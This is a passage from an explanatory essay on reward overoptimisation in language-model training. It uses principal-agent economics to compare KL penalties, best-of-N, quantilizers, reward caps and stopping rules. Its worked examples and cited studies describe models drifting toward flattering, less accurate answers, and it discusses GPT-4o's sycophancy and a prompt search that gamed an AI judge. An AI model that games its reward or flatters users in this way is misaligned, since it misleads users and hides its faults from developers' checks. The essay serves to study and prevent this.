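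Grading schemes can work like floors too. FrontierCode gives a score of zero to code that fails any criterion marked as a blocker, however good the code is otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A model therefore can't make up for a serious fault with several minor strengths. A floor on average accuracy offers less protection, because a model can meet it by doing very well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Neither floors nor ceilings work for a quality that the developer can't measure at all.

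### Choosing an agent who cares about the rest

If an employer can't measure something, she can hire someone who cares about it anyway. Economists have long argued that employers should look for workers who share their goals. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) argues that it can be better to hire someone who cares more than the employer does about whatever is badly measured.

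In their model, a manager divides a company's resources between profit and social impact, and she knows more than the board about how productive each will be. A bonus for profit leads her to move resources towards profit when doing so would raise measured profit most, which is usually what the board wants. It also leads her to give profit more resources on average, which the board doesn't want. Weakening the bonus reduces both effects. A manager who already leans towards social impact offsets the second effect but leaves the first in place.

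The table works through a case where measured profit has a correlation of 0.9 with the real thing and measured impact a correlation of only 0.1. (The other parameters are all set to 1.)

| | Manager who agrees with the board | Best manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share she would give to impact without a bonus, compared with the board's preference | Equal | 0.20 higher |
| Bonus rate for profit | 0.32 | 0.35 |
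| Bonus rate for impact | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average share she gives to impact, compared with the board's preference | 0.13 lower | Equal |
| Gain from using incentives | 0.152 | 0.165 |

The biased manager gets a stronger bonus for profit and a weaker one for impact, and on average divides resources just as the board would like. The improvement is modest, at about 9% of what incentives add, and disappears if both goals are equally well measured. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026), an earlier paper with nearly the same model, lists other cases where the board should choose a manager who agrees with it, such as when the manager has no useful private knowledge or when the measures are either perfect or worthless.

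This conclusion differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's, which was to weaken rewards across all competing tasks. It may also depend on the details of the model. Chaigneau and colleagues note that in a 2016 model by Bénabou and Tirole, people who care more about the unmeasured task get profit incentives that are no stronger, and may be weaker. The real-world evidence is only suggestive. Hospitals, for example, tie their chief executives' pay mainly to financial results rather than quality of care. That would make sense if hospitals hired executives who already cared about patients, but also if the hospitals mostly cared about money.

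A developer's choice of base model is only loosely analogous. She might start with a model that insists on accuracy more than she wants the final model to, perhaps because she fine-tuned it on blunt corrections, and then reward friendliness. In the New Zealand example, suppose the base model gives the wrong paragraph 5% of the time instead of 20%. After training with β = 1, the model gives the wrong paragraph 11% of the time instead of 37%. With β = 0.25, it does so 61% of the time instead of 88%. The more careful base model helps in both cases, but under the stronger optimisation of β = 0.25, the trained model still gives the wrong year more often than the right one.

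## Choosing how strongly to optimise the reward

Even with a careful base model, the developer has to decide how hard to optimise. If her reward leaves out something important, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests a low-powered incentive, and she can create one in at least five ways:

- She can raise β. If one answer scores a point more than another, training multiplies its relative odds by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 but only 1.6 when β is 2.
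- She can stop training early, before the policy has moved far from the base policy.
- She can use a smaller N in best-of-N, which gives the system fewer chances to find an answer with an unusually high score.
- She can cap the reward, so that the model gains nothing by pushing a score above the cap.
- She can sample at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the base policy's answers instead of taking the very best. This method is called a quantilizer, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trace it to a 2016 paper by Taylor.

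These controls differ in how much they can raise the probability of a single answer. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, and a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth can make it at most ten times as likely. A KL penalty with weight β sets no such limit by itself, but if every reward lies between 0 and B, the limit is exp(B/β).

All five keep the model closer to the base policy, which corresponds to the fixed wage in Proposition 1. They therefore protect accuracy only if the base policy is already fairly accurate, and they also preserve its faults.

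### A worked example

Suppose the base policy gives three kinds of answer. Plain answers make up 55% of the total, score 0 and are accurate 60% of the time. Warm answers make up 40%, score 1 and are accurate 80% of the time. Flattering answers make up the other 5%, score 2 and are accurate 40% of the time. The table shows the exact solution of the training objective at several levels of optimisation pressure, 1/β.

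| Pressure | Plain | Warm | Flattering | Accuracy | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 67.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 49% | 10% | 67.8% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 27% | 54% | 18% | 67.2% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 9% | 47% | 44% | 60.7% | 1.35 |
| 3 | 2% | 28% | 70% | 51.6% | 1.68 |

A little optimisation pressure improves accuracy because it mostly replaces plain answers with warm ones, which are more accurate. Accuracy peaks at a pressure of about 0.56 and returns to its starting level at about 1.05. After that, flattering answers crowd out the warm ones. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the reward would not notice the fall in accuracy.

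She wouldn't foresee the loss from measurements at low pressure either. Shapira and colleagues show that when pressure is weak, a quality changes by roughly the pressure times that quality's covariance with the reward among the base policy's answers. The covariance for accuracy is 0.025 here, so a pressure of 0.1 should raise accuracy by 0.25 percentage points, and the exact increase is 0.24. The same approximation would predict a gain of 7.5 points at a pressure of 3, but accuracy actually falls by 15 points.

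The other controls can do better than a KL penalty in this example. The table shows the accuracy they give.

| Control | Gentle | Stronger | Strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | N = 3: 71.0% | N = 16: 57.6% | N = 64: 41.5% |
| Quantilizer | Top half: 74.0% | Top quarter: 72.0% | Top tenth: 60.0% |
| Reward capped at 1 | Pressure 1: 70.7% | Pressure 2: 73.3% | Pressure 3: 74.7% |

Best-of-N and the quantilizer use only the ranking of the answers, so the size of the flattering answers' lead in score makes no difference. The cap removes their lead over the warm answers. It works this well only because it is set at exactly the score above which higher-scoring answers are no longer better. A cap of 2 would change nothing, and a developer can find the right level only by measuring something other than the reward.

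### When the reward and the quality conflict from the start

Now suppose that warm answers are accurate only 50% of the time and everything else stays the same. Accuracy starts at 55% and falls by exactly 10 percentage points for each point of reward gained, at any pressure. A pressure of 0.5 raises reward by 0.19 points and lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while a pressure of 3 raises reward by 1.18 and lowers accuracy by 11.8.

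Weakening the optimisation therefore reduces the gain and the harm together, and accuracy is highest with no optimisation at all. A developer who also values warmth should optimise as hard as she can if a point of reward is worth more to her than 10 points of accuracy, and not at all if it is worth less. Moderate optimisation isn't a sensible compromise here, and to get warmth without losing accuracy she needs a different reward. Weak optimisation is most useful when the reward is roughly right for ordinary answers but wrong for the highest-scoring ones.

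### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on 90% of them, and optimised GPT-3 models to score highly on the smaller reward models. As optimisation continued, the score from the large reward model first rose and then fell, which researchers call overoptimisation.

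If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the true score followed these curves:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the smaller reward model and its training data. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

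Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons reached higher peak true scores. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, because that score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may be sensitive to the training settings.

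Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

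Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treated the scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores, and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the N that gave the highest true score.

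Their theory sets two limits on the possible gain. Suppose that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy at KL divergence K can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). A policy based on M comparisons can't raise it by more than

σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further movement from the base policy has little left to gain and risks overoptimisation. The second limit rises very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

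The measured peaks grew in proportion to √log M, as predicted, and with noise-free labels the fit explained 97–99% of their variation. When random noise reversed a third of the labels, the pattern still held, though the fit was slightly weaker. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies or use human ratings, but their result gives developers a useful guideline that they can optimise more when the reward model is trained on more data, though not much more.

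Laidlaw and colleagues give the clearest figures for the size of the fall, again using a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, but after training against a smaller reward model without any penalty, it scored 9.16.

True quality doesn't always rise and then fall as optimisation pressure increases. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes 2025 work on best-of-N by Khalaf and colleagues, which identified three other patterns: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement. In the last case, a developer who stops at the first decline would miss the later improvement. If warm answers in the worked example were accurate 30% of the time and the highest-scoring ones 90%, accuracy would start at 49.5%, dip to 48.3% at a pressure of 0.5, and rise to 72.7% at a pressure of 3.

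Wahi also reports overoptimisation without any model training. An automatic search changed a prompt so that the model's explanations used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Limiting the size of prompt edits wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a one-line instruction can greatly change behaviour.

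### A rule for stopping

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop optimising a reward to avoid this, provided the developer can put an upper limit on the reward's error. They represent a reward as a direction in the space of possible behaviour, and measure its error as the angle θ between that direction and the direction of the true reward.

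Suppose θ, the angle between the reward's direction and the true reward's direction, is at most 30 degrees. As long as training moves the policy within 60 degrees of the reward's direction, the movement is within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, so the true reward can't fall. At first the policy can move straight in the reward's direction. Later it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to turn aside, so each unit of movement gains less reward. The rule is to stop when the gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its largest possible value, or half that value when θ is 30 degrees.

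Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule also gave up a lot of reward, on average between 10% and 44% depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might start to fall. If the developer's estimate of θ is too small, the rule may not prevent the fall at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, which would be difficult but probably not impossible for a language model.

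### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as an answer's true value plus an error. The penalty can fail in this way when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential function decays. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

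Suppose one answer in a million scores 1,000 points by mistake. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If one answer in a trillion scores a million points by mistake, a policy can gain the same 10 points by giving such answers once in 100,000 times, at a divergence of about 0.00015. The KL penalty is then negligible and the average reward is excellent, but nearly all the answers are no better than before. If the rewards instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, gaining 10 points would take a divergence of 50.

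Kwa and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed reward allows this. But they also prove that the true value grows without limit as β falls if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be.

In tests, two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave scores that looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text strings that would fool the larger model found little to exploit. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13. Capping the reward removes the danger of heavy tails.

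Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it, and the worked example does too. Rewards in that example never exceed 2, so they have no heavy tail, but accuracy still falls because the highest-scoring answers are the least accurate.

### A penalty with a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues look for a penalty that works even when the errors depend on the answer. They need only the correlation ρ between the reward and the true value among the base policy's answers, which must be positive. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

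true gain ≥ (reward gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's answers. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy favours answers that the base policy rarely gives.

In the worked example, if we take the average accuracy of each kind of answer as its true value, ρ is 0.37. At a pressure of 0.5, the formula guarantees that accuracy rises by at least 0.6 percentage points, and it actually rises by 0.8. At a pressure of 2, the formula guarantees only that accuracy falls by no more than 8.7 points, and it actually falls by 6.3. So a developer who knew ρ could tell from the reward and the divergence alone that a pressure of 0.5 was safe. She couldn't always find such a pressure, because the formula doesn't guarantee that any policy will pass the test.

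Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the square root of the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. In their language-model experiment, the median true score over five runs rose from 16.37 to 16.94 with this penalty and to 16.81 with a KL penalty. Without a penalty, it was 9.16. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between the KL runs, so the choice of penalty mattered much less than having one.

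What the penalty compares matters more for agents that act over many steps. One of their simulations gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and its reward puts too much weight on saving money. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, so that each action looks normal, and the patient can still end up with dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual actions did no better than the base policy, while penalising unusual combinations of glucose levels and actions reduced the harm score from 72,600 to 47,600.

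### Reward design as a leader-follower game

A developer can reward an answer by more or less than its value, just as an employer can pay more or less than work is worth to her. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, study this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes its best reply. The developer leads by designing a reward between 0 and B, and the model follows with the exact solution of the training objective.

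In their example, a base policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the reward equals these values and β = 1, the model still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. If the leader exaggerates the difference by setting the reward to 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the slanted share falls to 31% and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

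The best reward gives B to every answer worth more than a threshold and 0 to every answer worth less. The threshold is the average value of the policy's answers after optimisation, because making an answer more likely raises the average only if the answer is worth more than the average. The leader can find this threshold for each prompt by sampling answers from the base policy.

This looks like the opposite of Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice, since the leader exaggerates differences instead of playing them down. The advice differs because Wang and colleagues assume that the learned reward captures everything the user wants. The only obstacle is then the KL penalty, which keeps the model too close to a biased base policy.

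If the learned reward is wrong, the method can backfire suddenly. With B/β = 2, applying it to the scores in the worked example gives warm answers and flattering answers the full reward, and accuracy rises to 73.3%. With B/β = 3, the policy can reach an average score above 1, so warm answers fall below the threshold. Only flattering answers earn a reward, and accuracy drops to 53.8%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by steering a model while it writes instead of retraining it. The method raised the average score in every comparison, for example from 3.23 to 3.33 with one technique. GPT-4 rated the method's answers at least as good as those from ordinary steering about two thirds of the time. A simple cap on the reward raised the score from 3.26 to 3.29 with one technique and lowered it from 3.10 to 2.96 with another. But Wang and colleagues mostly measured success with the same reward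 model that steered the answers, so these results provide little evidence about qualities the reward model leaves out.

### The case for optimising hard

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a reward may contain about what people want, some reward within that limit, optimised with some level of pressure, does better than having no information at all. They also acknowledge that a KL penalty or early stopping limits how much value a system can produce. When a reward is nearly right, that lost value may well be greater than the harm prevented.

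Competition makes it harder for a company to limit how strongly it optimises the reward. Suppose one company in the worked example trains at a pressure of 3 and another at 0.5, and users choose between their answers according to the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first company wins 71% of comparisons, although its answers are accurate 52% of the time and the second company's 68%. The second company can expect to benefit from its restraint only if users eventually notice which answers were wrong.

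Many developers of reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty, for good reasons. The penalty mainly protects against a reward model that is unreliable on unfamiliar answers. This protection is less necessary when maths answers are checked automatically, because the check works as well on unusual solutions as on common ones. A penalty would also discourage the long chains of reasoning that training is supposed to produce, because the base policy rarely writes them.

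Leaving out the KL penalty doesn't remove every restraint on the policy. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments, but their algorithm, PPO, already limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did.

Training on automatic checks doesn't necessarily harm unrewarded qualities. Yin and colleagues' model got better at conversation after maths training, though it had little conversational ability to lose. Their experiment also compared different rewards, so it can't show what a KL penalty would have added or prevented. The argument for dropping the penalty is strong for the correctness of a final answer, but much weaker for tone, honesty or clear explanations, which the check doesn't measure.

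### Choosing the strength from held-out measurements

A developer can forecast much of this before training. She samples, say, 64 answers from the base policy to each of several hundred questions kept out of training. The reward model scores every answer, and experts or fact-checkers judge each one on the qualities she cares about. For each β she is considering, she weights the answers to each question by exp(r/β) and averages the judgements. This estimates how the exact solution would do on those qualities at that β, and the same judged answers work for every β. She can also use them to calculate the best-of-N result for any N up to 64.

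The forecast gets less reliable as pressure rises, because the weight concentrates on fewer answers. The 64 answers are equivalent to about 64/(1 + χ²) equally weighted ones. In the worked example, that is 58 answers at a pressure of 0.5, 15 at a pressure of 2 and 6 at a pressure of 3.

She then sets a minimum for each quality and chooses the weakest optimisation pressure that meets every minimum and gives nearly the best overall result. Finding the exact peak is rarely worth the effort, because telling 67.8% accuracy from 67.0% with reasonable confidence would take nearly 30,000 judged answers from each policy, whereas detecting a fall from 67.0% to 60.7% takes about 450.

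During training, she saves copies of the model at several stages and has people judge new answers from each. The forecast can't replace this step, because the model's habits spread from one question to another and raters may find the trained model's mistakes harder to spot. She should compare several stages, since quality can dip and recover. She then needs to test the chosen stage on questions that played no part in the choice, because its high score will be partly due to luck.

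This procedure fails if the developer doesn't measure the quality that suffers. In the worked example, a developer who measured only warmth would choose a pressure of 3 or more and lose at least 15 points of accuracy without knowing it. OpenAI's release tests had the same gap and didn't detect GPT-4o's sycophancy. The procedure also fails if a measure misses the same flaws as the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues treated a large reward model as the truth, but decided not to train a language model directly on it because they found that strong enough optimisation could exploit it too.

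Low pressure gives some protection even to qualities that nobody has thought of. The average of any quality can't change by more than √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. Suppose that 90% of the base policy's answers include a necessary warning, which makes the standard deviation 0.3, and that nobody checks for it. With the divergences in the worked example, training could remove the warning from at most 10% of all answers at a pressure of 0.5, 22% at a pressure of 1 and 55% at a pressure of 2. Best-of-N can make any kind of answer at most N times as common, so a dangerous error that the base policy makes once in 10,000 answers could become up to four times as common with N = 4 and up to 64 times as common with N = 64. These are worst cases, and the real loss may be zero. But a developer who suspects that her list of qualities is incomplete has a good reason to choose a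 lower pressure than she would choose from her measurements alone.
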